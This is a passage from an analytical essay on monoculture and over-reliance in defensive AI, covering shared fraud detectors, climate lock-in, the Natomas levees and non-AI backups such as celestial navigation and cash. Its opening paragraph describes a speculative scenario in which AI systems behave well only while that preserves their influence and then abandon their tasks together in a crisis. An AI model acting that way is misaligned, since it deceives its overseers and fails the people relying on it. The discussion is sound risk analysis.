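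Christiano also suggests, more speculatively, that training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while good behaviour helps them keep it. During a crisis, these systems might have more to gain by abandoning their tasks. Many could reach that point at the same time without coordinating.

Each part of the scenario needs separate evidence. The tests of language models make it plausible that different systems would make similar mistakes under the same unfamiliar conditions. They don't test whether one system's failure would cause the next, or whether AI systems would seek influence. Failures could spread even if no AI system sought influence. For example, if one bank's fraud detector wrongly blocked millions of payments, shoppers might change how they paid, and the change could look suspicious to other banks' detectors.

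The scenario also depends on how much people can still do without AI. A bank that has kept enough trained investigators and up-to-date rules can contain a local failure before it spreads. The society Christiano describes has lost that ability, so even a fairly small shock could trigger the scenario.

### When one excellent system is better than many weak ones

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. Raghavan also co-wrote the theorem about hiring. Their paper is mainly about hiring, and some of its arguments apply better to defence than others do.

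If every bank uses the same fraud score and threshold, they will all wrongly block the same customers. Hedden and Raghavan address a similar fear about hiring, that a shared algorithm will exclude the same people everywhere. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This argument doesn't apply to a fraud filter, which has no fixed number of payments to approve. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people when every firm applies a fixed cut-off, as a simple fraud filter does.

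In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms with the same vacancy each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so the gap overstates the harm from shared mistakes. But it shows that a customer wrongly blocked by one model may have little chance of being accepted by a different one.

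Their strongest argument is that a single system can contain variety. A supplier could combine many different detectors and give every bank the average score, a method called ensembling. Hedden and Raghavan show that such a system can do at least as well as the separate algorithms it combines, and often better, though they are unsure whether it would be practical. It could also be harder to beat, because an attack that evades one detector may barely change the average. A regulator could examine one system more thoroughly than a thousand separate ones.

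The combined system would reduce shared errors of judgement, but it would still be one service. A faulty update could stop all its detectors at once, and a government order could withdraw them all. The system might also collect less information about new kinds of payment. If 1,000 banks make different decisions, some will approve an unusual type of purchase and discover that it is usually genuine, which can't happen if they all decline it. The supplier could avoid this by approving a small random share of doubtful payments, though this would let a few more frauds through.

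A shared system is better overall if the improvement in ordinary years outweighs the extra harm of banks failing together rather than separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 banks each lose £10 million in an ordinary year with their own weak detectors, or £6 million with an excellent shared one. Each detector has a 1% chance of failing in a year, which costs a bank another £50 million if it fails alone.

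With separate detectors, the banks lose an average of £10.5 billion a year: £10 billion in ordinary losses and £0.5 billion from ten failures. With the shared detector, they lose an average of £6.5 billion a year if failing together costs each bank no more than failing alone. The shared detector remains cheaper on average until a simultaneous failure costs each bank £450 million, nine times the cost of failing alone. At that point the average losses are equal, but with the shared detector the banks face a 1% chance each year of losing £450 billion at once. A government that might have to rescue the banks could reasonably prefer the separate detectors, even though they are weaker.

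Relying on one excellent system makes sense if it is much better than the alternatives on ordinary days, people would notice a failure quickly, and many failures at once would not do much more harm than the same failures at separate times. Spam filtering probably meets these conditions, because a failure mostly means unwanted email. The defences that keep payments moving or hospitals running are much less likely to meet them.

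There are also usually options between one shared system and a thousand separate ones. If half the banks used one excellent detector and half used another, the chance that detection failed at all 1,000 in the same year would drop from 1% to 0.01% if failures were independent, or to 0.3% if their correlation was 0.3. But with independent detectors, there would be about a 2% chance each year that detection failed at half the banks. That would still be serious, but the other half would have working detectors and perhaps some investigators to spare.

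## What climate lock-in suggests, and where the comparison breaks

Banks can split between two detectors only if a second good one still exists when they want it, and earlier choices may have driven it out of the market. Economists and climate researchers call it lock-in when past investments make changing course increasingly costly. Climate researchers also study protective measures that end up increasing the danger, and flood walls are a standard example.

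### How a market settles on one technology

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. Fraud detectors may have this property, because each new bank that uses a detector adds transactions for it to learn from.

Suppose half of all banks prefer detector A by 10 points and the other half prefer detector B by 10, and each customer adds one point to its detector's value. The banks choose one at a time, in random order. At first each bank takes the detector it prefers. But if A happens to get 11 customers ahead, even a bank that prefers B does better with A, so every later bank chooses A. It takes an average of 121 choices for one detector to get that far ahead.

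Nobody could predict the winner, and it need not be the better product. With as many customers, B might have become more accurate than A, but the early banks compared the detectors as they were. Changing the outcome also gets more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 11, a subsidy worth just over one point would persuade the next bank that prefers B to buy it. When A leads by 50, the subsidy would have to exceed 40 points. Arthur adds that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

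The model shows how a monoculture could form without anyone intending it, but it doesn't explain why a single bank would struggle to go back to its own investigators.

### Carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 to explain why economies keep burning fossil fuels when cleaner options exist. *Carbon Lock-In*, a 2016 review by Seto, Davis, Unruh and colleagues, distinguishes three types. Physical lock-in comes from long-lived equipment such as power plants, institutional lock-in from rules and organisations, and behavioural lock-in from habits and norms. The three reinforce one another, so breaking one can increase resistance in the others.

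Physical lock-in works largely through sunk costs. The owner of a coal plant has already paid for it, so a cleaner plant has to cost less to build and run than the old one costs just to run. Future emissions therefore depend heavily on how long the equipment lasts. By one estimate that Seto and colleagues cite, existing power plants would emit another 307 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each lasted 40 years, but 98 billion if each lasted 20.

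A bank would face the same comparison if its supplier raised the price of a fraud agent to £3 million a year and a human team would cost £2.5 million. If the bank has kept its team, it can switch and save money immediately. If it first has to spend £4 million on recruitment and training, it will take eight years to recover that cost.

Seto and colleagues call lock-in "normatively neutral" because it can preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones. A bank's habit of practising without its AI could be as persistent as a habit of trusting it. Owners of assets that work only with the existing system also have a reason to defend it, even when society would gain from changing it.

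### When protection increases vulnerability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defined maladaptation in 2001 as adaptation that increases vulnerability instead of reducing it. *Maladaptation* (Barnett and O'Neill, 2010) focuses on harm to "other systems, sectors or social groups". *Redefining maladaptation* (Juhola, Glaas and colleagues, 2016) covers both vulnerability that rebounds on the people a measure was meant to protect and vulnerability that shifts to others.

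Two of the five routes to maladaptation that Barnett and O'Neill describe are especially relevant to defensive AI. A measure can reduce people's incentive to protect themselves, and it can commit money and institutions to a path that is hard to leave. Their main example is Melbourne, which responded to a long drought by planning a large desalination plant and a pipeline. Households had already learned to use less water, helped by cheap rebates and public education. Barnett and O'Neill feared the two projects would shift responsibility to the government and undermine these new habits.

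They also criticise Santa Barbara in California, which built a $34 million desalination plant in 1990 and, by their account, never used it. The city called the plant an insurance policy, but they thought the city more likely kept it because of the money already spent. Santa Barbara brought the plant back into service in 2017 after years of drought, which shows that an idle backup can look like a sunk cost for decades before anyone needs it.

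The 2022 adaptation volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report concluded that maladaptation can lock in vulnerability that is difficult and expensive to change. One of its examples is sea walls, which protect people in the short term but can expose more people later unless they are part of a long-term plan. Shah, Haverkamp and colleagues (2025) object that researchers and the IPCC consistently describe maladaptation as unintentional when it is often foreseeable. A bank that cuts its investigators after adopting AI could likewise foresee the loss of capacity.

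### The levees around Natomas

The Natomas Basin is a low plain beside Sacramento, California, where two rivers meet. About 41 miles of levees surround it. If one fails, the basin could fill like a bathtub, according to the National Academies' *Flood Risk Management Behind Levees* (1995).

In February 1986 a flood sent about 15% more water down one of the rivers than its levees were designed to carry. The levees held, but a few more hours of rain would have caused a disaster. The US Army Corps of Engineers then estimated that the levees along the other river protected only against a 40-year flood, which has a 1-in-40 chance of occurring in any year.

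Three months after the flood, the city opened farmland in North Natomas to development. The owners of a basketball team that needed an arena led the campaign to open the land, according to the Sacramento County Grand Jury's *North Natomas* (2007). The poor rating would have stopped construction under federal rules, so the city asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to delay its new flood maps. FEMA refused, but in 1988 Congress gave Sacramento a four-year exemption, the first in the history of the federal flood insurance programme. One justification in the law was that stricter building rules might break up the local relationships that sustained flood protection.

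The city restricted new housing starting in 1990, and work in the early 1990s raised the levees. At the time of the National Academies' study, about 31,000 people lived in the basin and 86% of it was undeveloped. The study warned of a spiral in which protection attracts building, which creates demand for more protection.

In 1998 the Corps certified that the basin had 100-year protection, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Large-scale development began that year. In 2006 the Corps found that water could seep deep beneath the levees, which left the basin below the 100-year standard again, according to *American River Watershed Common Features Natomas Basin Project*, a page by SAFCA, the local flood agency. By 2007 North Natomas alone had about 60,000 residents, and the city was trying to add areas larger than the part already developed.

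FEMA redrew the Natomas flood map in December 2008. New buildings in some areas would have had to be raised as much as 20 feet above the ground, which in practice stopped construction, according to the City of Sacramento's *Natomas Floodplain*. A new designation replaced that map in June 2015. The public radio station WFDD reported that more than 100,000 people lived behind levees that had been rated for only a 33-year storm.

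These figures allow a rough calculation of the risk, if any flood reaches everyone in the basin:

| Situation | Residents | Chance of a flood each year | Average number flooded a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s population, rating after the 1986 flood | 31,000 | 1 in 40 | 775 |
| Later population, protection certified in 1998 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Later population, 33-year rating | 100,000 | 1 in 33 | About 3,000 |
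| Later population, 200-year protection | 100,000 | 1 in 200 | 500 |

Even if the certificate had been right, the average number of people flooded would have risen, because the population grew faster than the risk fell. With the protection residents actually had, that average roughly quadrupled. The 200-year levees would bring it below its original level, but a single flood would still affect more than three times as many people as it would have originally.

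The Corps would have found the seepage even if the land had still been rice fields, so the new houses didn't directly create the need to rebuild. But WFDD puts the cost of the Natomas work at $1 billion, which is much easier to justify for 100,000 people than for 31,000. Once the houses were there, leaving the levees alone was no longer a reasonable option.

The costs also continue for decades. SAFCA's *Final Engineer's Report* (2011) projected that the agency's own share would rise from $43.5 million to $97.9 million because of stricter design standards and new data about the ground and water levels. It proposed covering part of the increase with a charge on local property for up to 40 years. The Corps began rebuilding the last 24 miles in 2019, and work on one stretch was due to continue into 2026, according to RD 1000's *Natomas Levee Improvement Project* (2024).

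### How much building levees attract

Natomas might have grown anyway, because it is minutes from the centre of Sacramento and two major highways cross there. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, helps to separate the effect of levees from ordinary growth. It compared land use before and after the construction of thousands of US levee systems, over about 70 years. Urban growth accelerated more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties. Some counties showed the opposite, and the effect seems to have reversed over time, perhaps because of stricter regulation, which would mean that the spiral isn't inevitable.

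Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, studied neighbourhoods that gained levees after a 1936 federal law. House prices rose behind the levees, but the evidence that people moved in is mixed, because population density rose or fell depending on the method. In their simulation, a government that can't commit to a long-term plan builds much larger levees than one that can, and draws three to four times as many people into the floodplain, because people expect the government to protect them after they build there. The study has not been peer reviewed.

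A levee can also be worthwhile overall and still increase the danger for some people behind it. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a modelling study of one levee system on the Mississippi that prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. Up to a third of the homes behind it faced a higher risk of damage than they would have without the levees, because a sudden failure is so destructive. Nicholas Pinter, who led the study, says levees make sense where they protect valuable, concentrated property that is already there. He considers Natomas a mistake because most of the property was built after the levees.

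### Planning the next decision in advance

Adaptation pathways help planners avoid committing too early or too late. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out the method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be good enough. They then map which measures could follow it, choose indicators to monitor, and decide in advance which readings should trigger the next step.

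The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, applies this approach to London. The city relies on river walls and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against high tides. Nobody knew how far the sea would rise by 2100, so the plan kept several options open, from improving the existing defences to building a new barrier downstream. The agency monitors indicators such as sea level, the condition of the walls, how often the barrier closes and construction on the floodplain. A 2023 update brought forward the deadline for raising some of the river walls.

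The decision has to come well before the defence reaches its limit, because replacing it takes time. If conditions worsen at a steady rate, the trigger is

trigger = limit − rate of change × time needed to act.

Suppose a barrier can cope with 90 centimetres of sea-level rise, the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. Work on the replacement must start by the time the sea has risen 60 centimetres. If the rate increases to 1.5 centimetres a year, work must start by 45 centimetres.

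Keeping an option open costs money. A city that may want to build a new barrier later has to keep the site clear, maintain the old defences and pay for monitoring. Suppose reserving the site means giving up £2 million a year in rent for 30 years, or £60 million in total, and clearing it later if it isn't reserved would cost £500 million. Ignoring interest, the reservation is worthwhile if the chance of needing the site is above 12%.

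### From levees to detectors

In a footnote, Bernardi and colleagues compare limits on which AI systems exist to cuts in emissions, and adaptation to AI to preparation for the warming that still occurs. They use "path-dependent" to describe risks of harm that becomes permanent if nobody stops it in time, such as unrest after mass job losses. They don't consider whether defensive AI could itself become maladaptive. In *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, Gartner uses "AI lock-in" to describe firms that have lost the skills to correct their AI, but doesn't compare this to climate. Extending the flood case to defensive AI is therefore an inference from separate bodies of work.

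The comparison works as follows:

| Flood defence | Defensive AI |
|---|---|
| A levee keeps out ordinary floods | A detector stops ordinary attacks |
| People build on the dry land | The organisation takes on more volume and keeps fewer skilled staff |
| More property needs a stronger levee | More cases need a more capable detector |
| A flood gets past the levee | The detector fails, or misses a new kind of attack |
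| A set sea level triggers the next decision | A set level of fallback capacity triggers reinvestment in people and procedures |

The volume growth in the second row fits the comparison only if the AI caused it. If a bank starts offering instant loans only because its filter makes them safe enough, those loans are like houses that nobody would have built without the levee.

Dependence isn't always maladaptation, either. The bank in the earlier example that let its investigators and rules lapse still loses less on average than it did before AI, unless outages are very long. Like the Mississippi levee district, it gains overall but suffers more when its defence fails.

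A firm can set its decision point with the same reasoning as the Thames plan. The security team that cut its juniors from 60 to 10 would go from 30 seniors to 14 in just under ten years. Suppose 14 is the fewest who could run the defence by hand. If training a new senior takes three years, the firm has to start training replacements when it still has about 17 seniors. If it takes five years, the firm has to start at about 20, when the shortage still seems far off.

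Natomas also shows two ways a decision point can fail. The levees passed inspection in 1998, but the inspection did not reveal how much water could seep beneath them. A firm that counts its senior staff could make the same mistake if those people have lost their skills. A better measure would be the share of a past day's attacks that the team catches without AI. In 1988, when the rules would have limited building, the city and Congress suspended them. A bank's managers could just as easily lower their own minimum in a year when training looks expensive.

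### Where software differs from concrete

Software is much easier to replace than a levee, which weakens the lesson about the defence itself. Seto and colleagues note that people replace phones and computers long before they have to, but don't do the same with power plants. A company that has prepared might switch models in days, whereas Sacramento has spent decades rebuilding its levees. But quick replacement doesn't prevent lock-in across a whole market. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, increasing returns can let one technology take over much of a high-tech market because it has the most users.

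The people are harder to replace than the software. Gartner, which sells advice on the problem, says senior posts in software development, recruiting and law often take 12 to 18 months to fill. Training someone from scratch takes longer. The organisation behind the detector is therefore slower to change than the detector itself, much as the suburb behind the levee was harder to change than the flood map. This supports the lesson less strongly than the flood case does, because a firm can rebuild a team within several years, while a city can hardly move 100,000 people.

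Skill loss is also harder to see than new houses behind a levee. A firm may not discover that its analysts are out of practice until it tests them, so regular measurement is more important for defensive AI than for flood defences.

Unlike floods, attackers respond to a defence. A flood can be more severe than anyone expected, but attackers can also search for the weakest point. Engineers can estimate a 100-year flood from past records, although the 1986 flood showed how wrong such an estimate can be. Past attacks are a worse guide, because criminals can change their methods within a day of finding a gap. They could also exploit a published trigger. If a bank published how few attacks it could stop by hand, criminals could use that information, whereas London can publish the height of its flood walls without that risk.

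This difference strengthens the case for keeping a fallback rather than relying on decision points alone. The trigger formula works only if conditions worsen slowly enough for someone to act, so it suits the gradual loss of skilled staff. But if attacks can double overnight, a bank won't have time to train investigators after a trigger is reached, so it needs some of that capacity in place already.

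The comparison with levees also fails when someone withdraws a model. Customers lost Anthropic's newest models within hours in June 2026, and no official could remove a levee that quickly. When FEMA changed the Natomas map in 2008, the levees still gave the same protection as the day before, whereas a firm whose model disappears loses the protection itself. However, the public model returned after 19 days, and a flooded suburb would take far longer to recover.

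Organisations can safely rehearse the failure of defensive AI, which gives it a clear advantage over a levee. A bank can test its investigators on past payments without the AI while the real system keeps running, whereas Sacramento can't flood Natomas to find out how residents would cope.

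## Backups that work without AI, and what they cost

A bank can only rehearse an AI failure if it has something to fall back on. Non-AI redundancy means spare defensive capacity that keeps working when AI systems do not. A measure of this kind is a real backup if it passes four tests:

1. It fails for different reasons from the AI.
2. It has enough capacity.
3. It starts in time.
4. People exercise it regularly.

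A backup has to pass all four tests. The 20 investigators in the earlier example might have recent practice, work on separate systems and start within minutes, but they could still review only 400 of the 3,000 suspicious payments that arrive daily. A team large enough to review all 3,000 would be little help if nobody had tested the backup for two years and half the passwords had expired.

### Why a second AI model may not count

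A second AI model does well on capacity and speed. It can screen every payment, take over within minutes and stay in use by handling a small share of ordinary traffic. The first test is harder to pass, because language models often make the same mistakes and one government order can cover several suppliers. A second supplier's model protects well against a faulty update from the first supplier, but poorly against a new scam that neither model has learned to recognise.

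A bank can check a backup by listing the ways its AI might fail and asking whether the backup would still work in each case. A fixed limit on transfers would still work in most of them, because it doesn't depend on judging whether a payment is fraudulent. But if the limit is part of the AI supplier's software, it may disappear along with the model.

In an illustrative simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, one rule-based detector catches 61.6% of attacks, and three layers of them catch 95.2%. Adding AI that finds 30% of what each layer would otherwise miss raises this to 98.4%. If the AI stopped and the rules kept working, missed attacks would almost triple, from 1.6% to 4.8%, but the company would still stop most attacks. However, the simulation assumes that the layers fail independently, and therefore that they pass the first test.

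### Trained people

Non-AI measures fall into three groups, with examples in each area of defence:

| | Fraud | Cyber defence | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Investigators decide some cases without the model's score | Analysts trace a staged intrusion from raw logs | Moderators judge posts before they see the filter's verdict |
| Fixed rules | Payment delays, transfer limits, approval by two people | Approval by two people before anyone changes critical settings | A cap on how many strangers a new account can message |
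| Less need for detection | Phishing-resistant login | Network segmentation, offline copies, memory-safe code | No livestreaming from new accounts |

People who form their own view of a case usually fail for different reasons than a model does. However, they can handle only a limited number of cases, and practising without AI takes up some of their time. If 20 investigators at a bank each spend half a day a week working without AI, that uses 10% of their time, the equivalent of two full-time investigators. At an illustrative salary of £60,000, this costs the bank £120,000 a year.

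Investigators would learn little from practicing on a random sample of the payments that the model approved, because so few of those are fraudulent. In the earlier example, the model misses 100 frauds in a million payments, so about one approved payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. A team that checked 200 approved payments a day would come across about one fraud every 50 days. The bank should therefore mix in confirmed past frauds, which also lets it measure how many its investigators catch.

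### Delays, limits and second approvals

A fixed rule can reduce the number of payments people have to review. During an outage, the bank with 20 investigators could hold only payments above £1,000 to new recipients and let the rest through under a daily limit. If that leaves 400 payments a day to review, the team can keep up. The bank would lose more to small frauds but much less to large ones.

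A delay prevents fraud only if somebody uses the time to stop the payment. Suppose 10,000 payments a day qualify for a 24-hour delay, and 50 of them are frauds of £3,000 each. If customers realise their mistake and cancel 40% of these in time, the delay saves £60,000 a day but holds up 9,950 legitimate payments. The rule is worthwhile if holding up a legitimate payment costs the customer less than about £6 on average. Someone who is buying a house could lose far more than that, so the bank needs an exception, and criminals will coach their victims to ask for it.

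Having two people approve a payment works if they check it separately. If a forged invoice fools each of them 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, it gets past both 1% of the time. If the second person always trusts the first, the figure stays at 10%. A caller who convincingly impersonates the finance director can also fool both if neither calls back on a known number.

Rules that always apply are already in force when the AI fails and are constantly tested through use, but they inconvenience people every day. A stricter rule that applies only during outages causes little trouble until the bank needs it, but may then block thousands of wage payments. A bank can find this out beforehand by running the outage rule silently, recording which payments it would have held without holding them.

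### Giving attackers less to work with

The Five Eyes agencies put basic security before AI tools. Murray, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne, agrees, writing that organisations without basic security are using "a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door". He also wants the next generation of software to be "secure by construction", which is his field of research. Several existing measures reduce the number of attacks that defenders have to detect.

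**Phishing-resistant login** replaces the password with a secret key on the user's phone or computer. The device uses the key only for the real site's address, so a fake page gets nothing it can reuse, even if it fools the user. An attacker may still get in by persuading the help desk to reset the login or by infecting the device.

**Network segmentation** divides a network into parts that can't freely reach one another. If a company splits 1,000 computers into 20 equal segments, an intruder who breaks into one computer can at first reach only 49 others. The protection fails if one administrator's password opens every segment. It also doesn't stop a faulty supplier update that goes to every segment, like CrowdStrike's.

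**Offline copies** are backups that the company disconnects from its network so ransomware can't lock them. They don't help if an intruder steals data and threatens to publish it. They also fail the third test if restoring everything takes three weeks. A company can find out how long a restore takes only by practising on spare machines.

**Memory-safe code** is written in programming languages that stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory reserved for it. This removes a whole class of flaws, however good attackers' AI becomes at finding them. Programs can still fail in other ways. Cloudflare's newer proxy was written in Rust, a memory-safe language, and still crashed when it received an oversized file.

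Apart from offline copies, these measures work continuously and need no spare staff, so they pass the last three tests easily. They also reduce losses while the AI is running. Their main costs come at the start, when a company has to replace old software and redesign its network.

### The US Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy let a backup lapse and then tried to restore it. In 2000, its officer-training programme at civilian universities stopped teaching celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Naval Academy dropped the subject in 2006 and brought it back in 2015 on orders from the head of the Navy (Arneson, 2015, *Charting a New Course*).

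A sextant needs no satellites or electricity, so it passes the first test better than almost any other backup, but it is less precise than GPS. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that a skilled navigator may get within 1.5 miles of the true position, which is good enough in mid-ocean but not near rocks.

The academy's course included three hours on the subject. A U.S. Naval Institute article called this brief, and complained that most of the Coast Guard's sextants got more attention during annual inventories than from officers on watch. Arneson reports that nearly 600 midshipmen a summer also got some practical experience at sea.

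Regular practice proved harder to restore than teaching. GeoGarage's *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025), a reprint of an article by naval navigators, describes a five-day exercise aboard USS Essex but notes that the Navy doesn't regularly practise long ocean crossings without GPS. According to a passage from the article that Buppert quotes, the Navy has required ships to do a set of celestial calculations every day since 2015. One of the navigators who wrote the article asked more than 1,000 students on navigators' courses whether they had ever done a set, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that it was the first task they dropped when paperwork piled up.

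The Essex's navigator prepared her team with practice plots on earlier crossings. For the exercise, she planned to do every calculation by hand, without even the Navy's navigation program, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*. A backup that uses a ship's computer may fail along with the equipment it is supposed to replace.

To practise safely, the bridge team on another ship, USS Patriot, steered by the stars while colleagues elsewhere followed the ship's position on GPS and stood ready to warn them of danger, according to DVIDS's *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)*. A bank could copy this by letting investigators decide some live payments on their own, with the model stepping in only if they are about to approve a payment it rates as almost certainly fraudulent.

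Organizations can also draw on skills that others have kept. The US Merchant Marine Academy never stopped requiring celestial navigation. In gCaptain, the commander of the destroyer USS Benfold described his own skills as rusty and wrote that he had challenged four academy students, who were due to join his ship, to help his crew sail from Japan to Guam without GPS.

By mid-2026 the commander of the Navy's surface forces had ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings, according to the U.S. Department of War. Many crews ignored an earlier rule that required daily practice, so the new order alone is weak evidence that they now comply.

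### Ageing beacons behind GPS

Civil aviation kept a smaller version of its old navigation system as a backup. Before GPS, aircraft in the US navigated by a network of about 960 radio beacons called VORs. Keeping the whole network alongside the satellite system would have been too expensive, according to AOPA's *NextGen won't eliminate VOR navigation altogether*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided what minimum service pilots would need if GPS failed. An aircraft flying at least 5,000 feet above the ground should be able to receive a beacon's signal almost anywhere in the mainland US, and have an airport within 100 nautical miles where it can land without GPS. FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) explains that the agency could meet this standard with 594 beacons and close 302, partly because it approved the remaining ones for use at longer range. Pilots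 needed no new equipment. A bank could likewise choose which payments must continue during an outage and plan backups for only those.

The FAA also asks pilots to practise landing with the old beacons, and warns them not to load the approach into their GPS when they do. On larger aircraft, losing GPS can also affect systems less obviously connected to it, including the clocks and the system that warns of high ground.

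The weakness in this backup is maintenance. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in April 2026 that most of the FAA's ground beacons were more than 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable". The agency had no contract to buy new VORs, one type of beacon, and could not afford a full programme to develop them. It was considering repairing some with parts taken from others. The programme to close unneeded beacons was also due to end in July 2026 for lack of money, after 215 closures, leaving the agency with more old equipment to maintain. Airliners mostly rely on a different type of beacon as their backup, and the FAA doesn't expect to finish improving its coverage around busy airports until 2035.

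Satellite navigation sometimes fails over a wide area. Lawrence reports that in January 2026 disturbances in the upper atmosphere interrupted the US system that makes GPS accurate enough for precise landings. At one point it gave no vertical guidance anywhere in its coverage area. Less precise satellite approaches still worked, and so did the ground-based landing systems that the FAA keeps at airports used by airlines.

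In *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* (November 2025), the UK government announced £155 million, including £71 million to begin work on eLoran, a backup for satellite navigation that sends powerful radio signals from the ground. The government cites research that a 24-hour loss of satellite navigation could cost the economy £1.4 billion. If eLoran prevented half of that loss and cost only £71 million, it would pay for itself if the chance of one such outage during its lifetime were above about 10%. The actual threshold is higher because the £71 million only starts the programme.

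The UK currently has only one working eLoran station, which can provide the time but not a position, according to ESA's *Final Presentation of UK Time Distribution (NAVISP EL3-017)*. A procurement notice on Find a Tender lists contract dates from April 2027 to the end of 2030. The plan may pass the first test because the signals don't come from satellites, but it can't yet pass the others.

### Sweden's return to cash

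In Sweden almost everyone pays by card or phone. A cyberattack in 2021 stopped 800 supermarkets from trading normally, according to Fakti's *Why are cash payments being brought back in Sweden*, and officials now also worry about war and power cuts. Since 1 July 2026, a law described in the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* has required food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts to accept cash, with some exceptions.

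The Swedish government expected no extra cost for shops, because the vast majority already took cash. It expected a limited increase for the six banks that have to provide services such as change for tills, but gave no figure. Several public bodies and trade associations, including the financial regulator, criticised the cost analysis. No authority supervises the shops' duty to accept cash. *Rolle rückwärts?* on cash.ch reports that some shops had already announced they would ignore the duty.

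Cash can change hands without the internet, but supplying it takes machines, vans and staff. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, reports in its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) that Bankomat, the banks' joint cash-machine company, took over filling its machines from an outside firm in 2025. Between May and September, up to 30% of the machines were out of service at times.

The banks still met their legal target for access to cash, which is based on how far people live from a place to withdraw it. A county authority concluded that they met it largely because the count included ICA supermarkets, where only customers of two banks can withdraw money, and only if the till holds enough. By another official estimate, banks could remove 838 machines from the three biggest cities and still comply. Meeting a target based on distance is weak evidence that there would be enough cash in a crisis.

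Few people regularly use this backup. In a September 2025 survey, only 5% of Swedes had paid cash for their last purchase, according to cash.ch. The Riksbank asks households to use cash regularly so that the cash supply chain survives and people can still recognise genuine notes. It also recommends keeping about 1,000 kronor (roughly €90) at home for each adult. About eight in ten people say they have some cash at home.

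Besides cash, people in Sweden should be able to use a physical card and PIN to buy food, medicine and fuel even when data connections fail, under an agreement due to take effect on the same day as the law. Small businesses most often name cash or the phone payment service Swish as their fallback if their usual internet connection fails. But Swish also needs the internet, and the Riksbank is still looking for a way to make it work offline.

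### What a backup is worth

A planner can use expected losses to estimate how much to spend on a backup. Suppose the yearly loss, in invented units, is 100 before AI (L0), 40 with AI (L1), and 400 when the AI is unavailable (L2). If the AI is unavailable for a share *q* of the time, then by the earlier break-even formula, adopting AI lowers expected losses as long as *q* is below 60/360, or about 17%.

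A backup that reduces L2 to 150 saves *q* × 250, which is the most the organisation should pay for it each year on these figures:

| Time without AI | Expected loss with AI and no backup | Most the backup is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 9 hours a year) | 40.4 | 0.25 |
| 1% (about 4 days) | 43.6 | 2.5 |
| 5% (about 18 days) | 58 | 12.5 |
| 17% (about 2 months) | 100 | 42 |

At 1%, adopting the AI still cuts the organisation's expected loss by more than half, even though the organisation is heavily dependent on it, with L2 four times L0. Dependence can therefore be worthwhile, and a cheap backup can still be worth buying. For a bank that lost £10 million a year before AI, 2.5 units is £250,000. That would cover £120,000 of practice time for investigators and leave £130,000 for an outage rule, as long as the two together reduced L2 to 150.

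Restoring the old defence completely would be harder to justify, because reducing L2 further, from 150 to 100, is worth only another 0.5 units, or £50,000 a year. The backup is also worth less if it starts late. If outages last eight hours and the backup takes two hours to start, it covers three-quarters of each outage and is worth at most about 1.9 units.

Simultaneous failures make a backup more valuable, because L2 is higher when other institutions are in trouble too. A bank may find that every emergency investigator is already working for a competitor. Suppose the AI is still unavailable 1% of the time, but for a fifth of that time most other banks have also lost theirs, and losses run at 2,000 instead of 400. A backup that holds losses to 150 in both situations is now worth 5.7 units instead of 2.5, and about two-thirds of the 5.7 comes from the shared outages. A contract with an agency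 that has promised the same staff to 50 banks would provide much less of this value.

Hardening can be worth more than a backup because it also helps when the AI is working. In the basic example, a new login system that cut losses by 10% with or without the AI would save about 4.4 units a year, compared with 2.5 for the backup. The saving would be smaller if the AI already caught most of the attacks that the login system prevents.

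These figures are averages, and a bank that could not survive one very bad week should pay more for backups than they alone would justify. They also leave out harm to customers and other firms, which the bank may not pay for.

### When attacks move at machine speed

The strongest objection to backups without AI is that people are too slow. Criminals can hand over access to a hacked network in 22 seconds, before an analyst has opened the alert. Murray writes that AI finds software flaws orders of magnitude faster than before, and that defenders should assume their adversaries have AI as good as their own. If so, even well-trained investigators working without AI may catch very little.

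The objection is right that people can't match the AI case by case, but fixed limits and hardened systems don't depend on people reacting quickly. If an attacker's software takes over a bank account and attempts 500 transfers in a minute, a £2,000 daily limit caps that day's loss at £2,000. A login key that doesn't work on fake sites is useless to a phisher, however many messages he sends. These protections give people hours rather than seconds to decide what to do next.

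The reply is weaker when attackers can spread their effort across many accounts. With 10,000 stolen accounts, the same limit allows losses of £20 million in a day. The bank could also cap the total that all its customers send to new recipients, but the cap might stop honest payments on a busy day. An attacker could also trigger the cap to cause disruption.

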